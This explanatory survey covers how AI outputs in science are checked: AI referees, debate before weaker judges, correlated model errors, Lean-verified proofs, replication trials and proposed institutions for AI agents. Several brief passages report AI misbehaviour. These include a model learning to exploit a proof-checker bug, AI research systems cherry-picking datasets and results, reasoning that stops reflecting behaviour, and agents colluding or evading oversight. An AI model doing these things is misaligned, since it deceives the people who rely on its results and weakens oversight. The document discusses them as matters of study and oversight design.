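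How well AI reviewers find planted errors depends on both the model and its instructions. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Instructions of nearly a thousand lines raised Claude's share to 53% and Gemini's to 37% but barely changed GPT-5.5's. On machine learning papers, the same instructions helped all three.

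*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at AAAI, a large AI conference. The reviews cost less than a dollar per paper. In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and reviewers preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (2026), Hullman warns that style and authors' self-interest can sway such ratings. Hullman thinks AI is well suited to finding plagiarism, fake citations and missing materials, but less suited to judging a paper's scientific value.

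### Debate before a weaker judge

In another kind of debate, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a person or weaker model decides who is right. If this works, people could supervise systems that know more than they do. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

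In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they followed a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard from one consultant. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also found that debate helped human judges but consultancy didn't.

The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting of that study, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. Neither change is strong evidence by itself (*p* = 0.044 and 0.068), especially because the researchers tried several settings. Still, the results suggest that developers should test debate with the particular judge they plan to use.

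Debate may work best when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports experiments where only the debaters could read a passage. Each had a reason to quote the parts that helped its case, so the judge learned more than it did from a single consultant. Earlier researchers found smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge can usually see the whole problem. In these subjects, the judge mainly needs help checking the reasoning, and a weak judge may not be able to follow a correction.

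### Making a second opinion more useful

Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity to predict whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, choosing two models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

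A formula in Gorbett and colleagues' paper shows why the benefit is so small. If both models accept a false claim with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept it with probability

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

Suppose each model's error rate, *p*, is 20%. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint mistakes from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering each model's error rate to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces them to 6.8%. A more accurate checker from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family.

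Mixing models helps when their abilities are similar. Chen found that a group of different but equally good models beat repeated answers from one model. Ferreira and colleagues found that votes among several weak or middling models sometimes beat the best member by more than 10 points on knowledge questions. But giving copies of the same model different personalities made them less accurate.

Some shared mistakes can be detected without an answer key. If two models both mark "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" as true, they share an error, whichever claim is correct. But this test can't detect the error when both models get the comparison backwards, because each model's answers are consistent.

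There is less direct evidence about having models judge before they see one another's work. When Ferreira and colleagues had models write biographies of computer scientists, 54.6% of the checkable claims were correct in a single draft, 55.6% after debate, and 64.6% when the researchers pooled nine separate drafts from the same model. The advantage therefore came from pooling several drafts, not from writing them blind. Separate first answers still make a vote possible, and debates already begin with them.

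Tools and outside sources can give a checker information that another opinion from the same model can't. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers when it only read them, and 91% when it could also run code. For mathematical errors, the share it found rose from 55% to 71%.

Access to a source doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. The researchers had planted claims that misrepresented cited papers. Claude could download those papers, but its records show that it never did, and it found 27% of these errors. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, was required to retrieve and read the cited papers, and it found 47%. Skepthical also used models from three companies, so the retrieval requirement may not account for the whole difference. On machine learning papers, Skepthical found 53% of the citation errors and Claude found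 60%. Required retrieval brought no clear advantage there, probably because the models already knew that literature better.

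## AI results under proof checkers, referees and replication

A checker that reads every cited paper can still misunderstand one. Mathematicians can avoid this problem because an ordinary computer program can test a proof step by step without judging what it means. The most popular program of this kind among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft.

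### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose and leave out steps that an expert can fill in. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof leaves nothing out, down to the basic rules of logic. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows those rules, whether a professor or an AI model wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the writer.

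People do have to watch for shortcuts. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) gives the example of a one-line theorem that 2 = 2. A writer who hasn't finished the proof can type "sorry" in its place, and Lean will provisionally treat the theorem as proved. This also works for a false theorem, so careful reviewers have Lean list everything a theorem assumes, which exposes any hidden "sorry".

The kernel also can't check whether a formal statement matches what the writer meant to prove. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But the code allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would soon be noticed because nobody could prove the statement. It is more dangerous to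 accidentally add a condition that no number can meet, because the theorem then becomes trivially true and Lean will accept a proof of it.

Buzzard suggests four questions for anyone who hears that Lean has checked an AI-written proof. Does the formal statement match the intended one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean? Lean has had a bug that could have let a false proof through, and a model rewarded for passing a check may learn to exploit such a bug.

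Even checking that a formal statement says what it should can be hard. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The statement alone relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But if a definition were too broad, the theorem would still be true, only weaker than intended.

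### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. If it is true, every point where a function called zeta equals zero lies on a single line, apart from a known series of exceptions. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

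A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct and answered all four of Buzzard's questions. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound. The checks ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code could not interfere.

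The statement was also fixed in advance, much as in preregistration. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal version in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year earlier, so nobody could adjust it to suit the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the Mathlib files used in the check matched the official copies byte for byte.

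Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so a model related to the one that found the proof helped to test it. This matters less than it would with an AI referee, because the results came from conventional programs. Sutherland also published the files so that other people can repeat the checks. The fastest checker took just over three minutes on his hardware, but repeating the checks takes about 100 gigabytes of memory, and some proofs need more. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a much larger one. Boyle's readers had a similar problem with air pumps, although proof files are far easier to copy.

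Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) checked both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and six kernels accepted the shorter one.

Mathematicians know that the result is true, but they don't yet fully understand the argument. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with three AI systems, explains how the hypothesis follows from 13 other claims, but doesn't prove any of the 13 outright. People in the wheel experiments also had fast wheels before they understood them. Unlike a wheel, a theorem can't stop working when conditions change, so mathematicians mainly lack the ability to use the proof's ideas elsewhere.

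Lean made it unnecessary to rely on Claude's accuracy, but finding the proof still took a very capable model and months of guidance from an expert. A nearly perfect checker also makes the reliability of accepted results depend less on how often attempts succeed. Most of the answers that Aletheia's verifier passed were wrong, because correct attempts were rare. If correct attempts were even rarer, at one in a thousand, but a checker passed every correct proof and only one wrong proof in a million, about 99.9% of the proofs it passed would be correct. With such a checker, a weaker model would produce fewer theorems, but they would be almost as reliable.

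### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had released far more results a month earlier, with less checking. On 6 October, it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one sign error had invalidated an argument in the first and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty argument if somebody had formalised it.

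The manuscripts with Lean code are probably more reliable, but the withdrawals are weak evidence for it. The three withdrawn manuscripts shared one mistake, so they amount to little more than one observation, and a manuscript picked at random would have had no Lean code 55% of the time. The withdrawal rate is 0.4% (three out of 722), but that would be the error rate only if someone had checked all the other manuscripts. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

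Buzzard checked the Lean code and found that, of the 290 results that came with code, about 38 had code that did not even state the main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One manuscript offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Buzzard wrote in mid-November that many of the other results had not yet been through all four of his tests, though he had no reason to expect failures.

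Much of the remaining work has fallen to volunteers. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) describe the write-ups as hard to understand and sometimes missing citations, and invite students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite and review them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release the "beginning, not the completion".

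### When a theorem is true but its importance is unclear

In November 2026, Anthropic also released AI-generated results about lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to resist quantum computers. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Lean had checked the proofs too. But users of the codes needed to know whether the results put their data at risk, which Lean can't determine.

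Anthropic shared the results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), an expert panel. Two weeks later, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the main result, a new quantum attack, falls far short of breaking the current American standards. The attack becomes relatively fast only when *n*, the size of each structured part of the code, is very large.

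An attack can be a major theoretical advance and still be useless in practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best old attack takes 2^(0.3*n*) steps and the new one takes 2^(20(log₂ *n*)²).

| *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2⁷⁷ steps | 2¹²⁸⁰ steps |
| 65,536 | 2¹⁹⁶⁶¹ steps | 2⁵¹²⁰ steps |

The new attack is far better in the second row but far worse in the first. The two standards that CIRG assessed keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding more parts. CIRG estimates that the real attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even for their smallest versions.

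*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also finds no practical threat. The two assessments aren't fully independent, since Anthropic's own paper says the attack is impractical against these standards. The experts are less certain about the future. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will matter for real systems. It therefore recommends combining codes that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery is less likely to break them all. The same reasoning favours reviewers who make different mistakes.

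Anthropic also said that it had found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice code with ordinary computers. This is reassuring only if Anthropic tried hard to find one. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which codes withstood the attacks and how much effort they made, much as reformers in psychology ask journals to publish negative results.

Openness can be risky. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in other cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first and did not publish their methods. Hooke hid his law of springs to protect his priority, and the companies withheld their methods because of the risk from attackers, but in both cases secrecy kept most experts from testing the claim.

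### People and AI reproducing social science

Researchers can rerun an analysis in economics or psychology to see whether they get the published numbers, although no program can certify the finding. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment that randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams to test whether AI helped with this work. Some teams used no AI, some used ChatGPT however they liked, and the rest had to let ChatGPT lead and could not read the paper, data or code themselves.

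Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published study, look for coding errors and propose two extra tests of the findings. The organisers had already reproduced the selected results.

| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
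| Proposed two good extra tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the 37% figure doesn't show what AI can do now. It may also have understated what those models could do, because the teams worked through a chat window and had to pass files and error messages to them by hand.

The results in the second column may take longer to go out of date. Teams with ChatGPT reproduced results about as often as teams without it but found fewer than half as many major errors, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.006). One possible reason is that people check less carefully when they expect a tool to catch errors. However, among the 35 AI-assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT more tended to find more errors. This is evidence against that explanation, but it is weak because the sample is small. If the effect is real, giving a journal's checkers an AI assistant could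 weaken their checks.

Reproducing a result tests less than replicating it. A team that reruns the original code on the original data will reproduce any flaw in the study's design. In the SCORE programme, results held up more often when researchers reran the analysis than when they collected new data.

Two benchmarks from 2025 tested AI without a human team. In REPRO-Bench, AI agents rated how reproducible 112 social science papers were, on a scale from 1 to 4. The best existing agent gave the correct rating 21% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing. The benchmark's creators built a better scaffold, which reached 37%. SPOT tested models on 91 errors in published papers, all serious enough to lead to corrections or retractions. The best model found 21% of them, and only about 6% of the problems it reported were among the known errors. Newer systems did much better in the astrophysics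 and machine learning tests, but the errors in those tests were planted and may be easier to find than errors that got past referees.

### Cheap claims and expensive checks

AI makes papers easier to write, which can overload the people who check them. *Toward an Engineering of Science* (Ma, 2026) argues that scientific institutions have long relied on the effort of writing a paper to discourage careless work. If that effort disappears and checking remains slow, plausible but unreliable papers will accumulate faster than anyone can remove them.

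AI could make a journal less reliable by adding unsound submissions, even if its referees stay just as good. Suppose a journal receives 300 sound papers and 700 unsound ones, and its referees approve 80% of the sound papers and 20% of the unsound ones. It publishes 240 sound papers and 140 unsound ones, so 63% of its published papers are sound. If AI adds 1,000 more unsound submissions, the journal publishes 340 unsound papers, and only 41% of its published papers are sound. If overworked referees also begin to approve 30% of unsound papers, the figure falls to 32%.

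Referees in some fields are busier. NeurIPS received about 1,700 papers in 2014, 9,100 in 2021 and more than 21,000 in 2025. Much of that growth came before AI could write a paper, so AI can't be the only cause. AI is more directly implicated in a rule change at arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before review. In October 2025, its computer science section began to require that survey articles first pass peer review elsewhere, because AI had made them so easy to write. Ma also cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. Some referees, whether overloaded or tempted, have evidently let AI do their reviewing.

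OpenAI's release gives a sense of the scale. If two referees spent 20 hours each on every one of the 722 manuscripts, they would need about 29,000 hours in all, or some 16 years of full-time work. (The 20 hours are a guess, and many of these proofs would take longer.)

Ma doesn't expect better models alone to solve the problem, because people who want to publish many weak papers can keep using cheap models, and a verifier must examine every paper separately. The second reason is less persuasive, because AI can check many papers at once and cheaply, as the AAAI trial showed. Some of Ma's evidence that automated checks work poorly comes from SPOT and REPRO-Bench, which tested older models.

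In mathematics, checking now takes much less work too. According to Hales, people spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can now verify their own papers. People still need time to read the definitions, though. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that formalising everything as fast as possible could do lasting damage.

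The imbalance is likely to be worst where a check requires new observations. Rerunning an existing analysis costs about $365 per study on average at leading economics journals, according to figures that Brodeur and colleagues cite, and AI could plausibly reduce that. AI can do less to reduce the cost of recruiting a thousand volunteers or following patients for five years.

Ma proposes that authors publish a map of their argument alongside each paper, showing which evidence and assumptions support which claim. The idea comes from large Lean projects, where such maps let many people work on small pieces of a proof. Referees could check one link at a time without working out the structure themselves. Ma has built a prototype but reports no test of whether it saves referees time or helps them find more errors. An AI model could also draw a convincing map of a bad argument, and outside mathematics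 there is no proof checker to reject the argument.

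## Arguments about whether AI needs institutions like those of science

Proof checkers cannot test most scientific claims, so people who use AI in science have to decide how else to test its conclusions, and whether a good enough AI would need testing at all. Few experiments address these questions directly. Most arguments start from a fact about people and assume it also applies to AI.

### Rules for unreliable reasoners

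Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, explained in *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality* (2008) why science might need rules. His premise is that scientists are stubbornly attached to their own theories and can't be trained out of it. Science therefore lets them win an argument by making a new prediction, doing the experiment and having the result replicated, so it doesn't rely on finding impartial judges. They can win only by risking defeat, so their stubbornness leads them to keep running tests, and the system becomes somewhat more trustworthy than the people in it.

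The rules also make people wait for a decisive experiment, even when someone who weighs the existing evidence correctly may already know the answer. Yudkowsky's example is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which he thinks good reasoning already favours. He was writing about people, but his premise that the rules exist to make up for bad reasoning suggests that an AI that reasoned well enough could do without them.

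Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a referee rejects 80% of false conclusions and 5% of true ones. If a reasoner is right 70% of the time, refereeing 1,000 of its conclusions raises their reliability from 70% to 92% but discards 35 true ones. If a reasoner is right 99.9% of the time, the same referee discards about 50 true conclusions to catch at most one false one, so many users would be better off without it.

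But someone first has to establish that the reasoner is right 99.9% of the time. An AI that makes an average of one error per 1,000 answers would get 3,000 in a row right about 5% of the time. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 checked answers without a mistake to be fairly confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000, and each kind of question needs its own test.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes AI preemptionism, the view that the output of a demonstrably superior AI should replace a user's own reasons, not just add to them. Lange also considers standard objections, such as the danger of uncritical deference. The view has some appeal, since an expert who agrees to be outvoted by two weaker colleagues becomes less accurate. But an AI can demonstrate its superiority only through external checks, so even a preemptionist needs them at the start and again when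 the model or the subject changes.

### Being right and being trusted

Scientists also have to convince colleagues who can't read their thoughts, and even a perfect reasoner has this problem. Suppose an AI that reasons perfectly gives a hypothesis a 50% chance, then finds evidence that is 10 times as probable if the hypothesis is true. It raises its estimate to 91%. A colleague who reasons equally well, but whose background knowledge had put the odds at 100 to 1 against, sees the same evidence and raises its estimate only to 9%. Better reasoning could not settle this disagreement, because neither has made a mistake, but an experiment could. If the experiment gives a result that is 1,000 times as probable if the hypothesis is true, their estimates become 99.99% and 99%.

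Checks can therefore make conclusions more accurate and give other people a reason to accept them. A better model reduces the need for checks that catch its mistakes, but it does much less to reduce the need for checks that convince outsiders, because those depend on what outsiders can verify. Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean let mathematicians accept it without trusting Claude or Anthropic, though it didn't make the proof any more correct. People can also trust a claim too much or too little. Many scientists believed in N-rays, which don't exist, and a referee dismissed Waterston's theory of gases, which was largely right.

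Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, makes a similar distinction between verified signal and legitimacy. A claim has verified signal if somebody has reproduced it or tested it hard. Legitimacy is the social authority that leads a community to treat a judgement as settled. Lovén argues that both become scarce when AI can produce competent-looking judgements for almost nothing. An institution gains legitimacy when its judgements match reality, and loses it when, for instance, it relies on AI-written reviews that nobody has verified. The loss can be slow, so a journal may keep its reputation for some time after its checks stop working.

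Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026), a philosophical blog post, argues that an answer is fragile if it comes without steps that people can follow. At the research frontier, someone very skilled has to check the answer, so justification is partly social even in mathematics. Formal proof reduces this problem, but people still have to agree that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

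In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, but still want people to direct research and understand its results. They think understanding is valuable in itself. They also argue that people who understand a result can notice when an AI fails in a new area or pursues the wrong ends, and that a society can't govern itself if it can't contest the claims it acts on.

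They propose labelling a finding "verified" when accepted methods have confirmed it, and "understood" when people can also explain, defend and challenge it. People could use a verified finding before anyone understood it, as doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century and still use lithium. But authors who relied on such a finding would have to say that it was not yet understood.

Only the argument about noticing failures concerns reliability, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that it would be weaker if researchers could verify that AI systems pursue the ends people intend. Such verification would not affect the other two arguments, but they depend on what someone wants from science. A patient waiting for a cure may care little whether anyone understands it, and Heidari and Mohseni concede that explaining results that already work takes time away from finding new ones.

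### Reputation, punishment and questions

In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a July 2026 conference paper, Mo notes that people, like AI agents, can't fully explain their own reasoning. We still accept scientists' explanations because scientists who give unreliable ones lose credibility, the community can exclude those who cheat, and colleagues can ask follow-up questions. An AI agent has no reputation or career to lose, and its answers to such questions may not reflect how it reached its result. Mo concludes that "observable workflows" must replace these social pressures.

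In an observable workflow, software records the AI agent's prompts, outputs and decisions, and links each conclusion to the data and experiments behind it. If somebody finds a fault in a dataset, the software flags everything that depends on it. Automated checks test for inconsistencies and basic statistical errors. People inspect random samples and anything unusual, and fully review high-stakes claims. A named person is responsible for verifying each of the agent's contributions.

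Mo cites Luo and colleagues, who evaluated two AI research systems and found faults such as choosing favourable datasets and selecting results after seeing them. A reader could easily miss these faults in the finished paper, and the evaluators needed the logs and code to detect them. This is good evidence that records help reveal such faults, though it comes from only two systems.

However, sampling can reveal a problem while missing most of the errors. Mo imagines a laboratory where an AI suggests 10,000 chemical compounds, 1% of which exploit quirks in the data. A random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of these 100 bad suggestions, but on average it contains only three. Even if reviewers recognise all three, the other 97 remain. The laboratory would still have to trace the cause, and the links between data and conclusions should help it do so.

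A philosophical dispute lies behind Mo's argument. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, distinguishes trust in a colleague, who can betray us, from reliance on a tool, which can only disappoint us. On a widely accepted view, scientists can't recheck everything their colleagues do, so they need to trust people who can take responsibility for their own work. They can rely on a complicated instrument if some trustworthy person understands it. Koskinen argues that many AI systems don't meet this condition, because nobody fully understands how they reach their results.

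Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that people can take responsibility for things they don't fully understand. Parents are commonly liable for damage a three-year-old does, though they can't always explain the child's behaviour. Scientists' minds are opaque too, and Peters thinks that scientific communities adopted training, reporting guidelines and replication partly for that reason. AI developers can impose similar external controls and let independent auditors check them. Ortmann goes further in *Of Opaque Oracles*, arguing that scientists can rely on an opaque system such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold2 without the kind of trust Koskinen describes.

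Peters and Ortmann make a good case that opacity alone doesn't make AI unusable in science. But their argument doesn't remove the difference in incentives pointed out in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta and colleagues, 2026). Fabricating data can end a scientist's career but has no consequences for an AI. The company behind the AI could lose customers and damage its reputation, but one wrong answer among millions matters much less to the company than a fabricated paper does to the scientist who wrote it.

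Observable workflows also have weaknesses. In the Google training run with the misplaced penalty, the model's written reasoning became a worse guide to its behaviour, so a record of an agent's actions is safer evidence than its explanation of them. Detailed records cost money, and Mo acknowledges that they could put poorer laboratories at a disadvantage and discourage exploratory work.

There will also be too many records for people to read. Mo doubts that AI can solve this, because somebody would then have to verify the verifier, and so on until a person makes a judgement. But the chain can also end in a proof checker, a measurement or a successful replication. Human judgement isn't especially reliable, since referees miss many planted errors.

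### From human culture to AI

Another argument is that, because people succeeded as a species mainly through culture, AI will also have to advance through societies. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, say that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect AI to follow the same pattern, and recommend putting as much effort into building institutions for agents as into building the agents.

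The online essay *Limits to Learning* uses Joseph Henrich's work to argue that no single AI could suddenly surpass everyone else. It compares training a language model on human text to the way people copy what others have worked out. A learner who has copied everything must go back to trial and error, which is slow, and more intelligence can't replace the missing observations.

In a 2025 interview with Henrich, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the opposite possibility, that a future AI could do alone much of what a civilisation does by dividing up the work. People have to spread knowledge across many specialists because each person has a short life and limited memory, and has to learn from scratch. An AI can copy everything it knows to another AI, and a future one might be able to consider the whole internet at once and have the equivalent of a doctorate in every field.

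Henrich agreed that AI could greatly expand the collective brain, the network of people through which he thinks ideas spread and improve. But he worried about losing things that help human groups innovate, such as chance meetings, copying errors that turn out to be improvements, and shocks like wars and pandemics. He said he had no strong opinions on the matter. Patel suggested that AI organisations could copy a successful culture exactly and try out many others. Henrich replied that a perfect copy may stop working when circumstances change, though keeping many variants could help.

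Current models complicate the comparison because they train on the products of human culture. A model can learn long division or how to design a clinical trial from text, without belonging to a school or a laboratory. To that extent, AI benefits from human culture without needing a society of its own. But the text is useful partly because human institutions filtered and corrected it, and a model can't find out whether a new drug works by reading alone.

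AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, surpassed centuries of accumulated human skill within days. It had no society, but the rules gave it a correct result for every game. *Limits to Learning* treats Go as an exception because self-play supplied almost unlimited data, which is unavailable in most of the real world. This suggests that an AI needs accurate feedback, and that a society is one way to get it.

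Even if AI needs culture, it may need only inherited skills, not peer review and replication. Henrich and Muthukrishna say that political, legal and scientific institutions can turn mobs into wise crowds, but their claim is about people, and a crowd of identical models may need different rules.

### Institutions for copies

Scientific institutions developed among people who differ in training, interests and temperament. A thousand copies of one model lack much of this variety, so an institution that treated each copy as an independent referee could place great confidence in an error they all made.

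Shared habits may also narrow what AI systems investigate. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns of a "cognitive monoculture" and a similar narrowing in the papers that AI scientists cite, but says researchers still need to find out whether AI scientists systematically favour certain ideas. If they do, they may all work on the likelier approach and leave the alternative untried, as in the example of the nine scientists. Heidari and Mohseni note that more capable systems might compensate by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods.

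This is a better reason to redesign institutions for AI than to do without them. Copies make some rules easier to follow. Nobody could make the fingerprint examiners forget the story about the Madrid bombing, but a developer can start a fresh copy of a model that has never seen the story or the first verdict. The developer can also give the story to one copy and withhold it from another, which would show directly how much the story affects the verdict. A replication with new data can expose an error that every copy shares, as long as the copies don't all misread the data in the same way.

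### Checks that become habits

Some people expect scaffolds to be temporary. They think developers will find a checking procedure that works, train the next model to follow it without being told, and then drop the scaffold. Models trained with reinforcement learning already recheck their work unprompted, so at least some scaffolds do turn out to be temporary.

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, suggest that even debate can take place within a single model. They compared the written reasoning of two models trained to reason with that of several ordinary models on 8,262 problems. DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than a closely related ordinary model to ask itself questions and answer them, even after the researchers accounted for the length of its reasoning. It also changed perspective and reconciled conflicting views more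 often.

The researchers then trained small models on number puzzles, rewarding them only for correct answers in the right format, but the models also began to question themselves and shift perspective. Models that had first seen examples written as conversations improved faster than those that had seen monologues, especially early in training. This is some evidence that the conversational style helps, though these models were small. The "voices" all come from one model, so they may share its misconceptions, and another model did the labelling.

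*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) makes this kind of absorption a goal. A model answers each problem several times, and the method keeps the problems where the answers differ. It then trains the same model both to solve problems and to judge between competing answers.

The evidence that stronger models outgrow scaffolds is mixed. Detailed reviewing instructions helped GPT-5.5 little on astrophysics papers, as one would expect if it had already learned what the instructions contained, but they did help it on machine learning papers. The 25,000-run study can't settle whether stronger models outgrow scaffolds because its scaffolds were minimal.

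Training can teach a model to follow a rule, such as looking at the sample size every time, but it can't make the model an external check on its own work, like a second laboratory with new data or a referee reading its argument for the first time. Human scientists also absorb the norms of their field, but journals still send their papers to referees. Better habits leave fewer mistakes for external checks to find, so developers may reasonably drop some checks as models improve. They would need to keep measuring the remaining mistakes to know which checks to drop.

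### Törnberg's principles and a possible experiment

In November 2026, Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* proposed seven principles for institutions made up of AI agents, drawing on research into how human groups cooperate and produce knowledge. The table gives the principles in plain words and shows how each might apply to agents that do research.

| Principle | Possible rule for AI research agents |
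|---|---|
| Contribute in return for benefits | Those who run agents must provide adequate reviews to earn the right to submit papers |
| Keep authority accountable | Editors and reviewers gain authority through good performance, and authors can appeal |
| Separate different functions | Reviewers judge whether a claim is sound separately from how much attention it deserves |
| Protect independent views | Reviewers come from different operators and model families, and give verdicts before seeing one another's |
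| Reward criticism and correction | Replications and substantive challenges earn credit, and the record shows a claim's current standing |
| Keep people in charge of goals | People set priorities and acceptable risks, and agents choose their methods |
| Learn and adapt | People compare rules experimentally and revise them |

Several of these rules address the problems with copies. An operator can replace an agent or give it a new identity, so a bad reputation may not follow it. Törnberg therefore wants the people or organisations that run agents to be accountable. Independent verdicts address shared errors, though using different model families has reduced those errors only modestly in tests. Törnberg also expects agents to exploit some rules. For example, agents that earn credit for reviewing may write superficial reviews or collude.

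He proposes testing whether principles from human institutions work for AI by comparing populations of agents that have the same underlying models, tasks and resources but different rules. For example, one population might require reviewing while another leaves it voluntary, or one might have reviewers judge separately while another lets them deliberate. Changing several rules in different combinations would show whether they strengthen or weaken one another's effects.

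Törnberg wants to measure two kinds of outcome, collective capability and collective alignment. Capability covers discovery, accuracy, productivity and error correction. Researchers could test it with problems that have verifiable solutions, manuscripts with known errors and outside replications. Alignment concerns whether the agents stick to authorised goals and resist unauthorised coordination. A rule could improve one and worsen the other. For example, sharing more information could help agents solve problems but also help them evade oversight.

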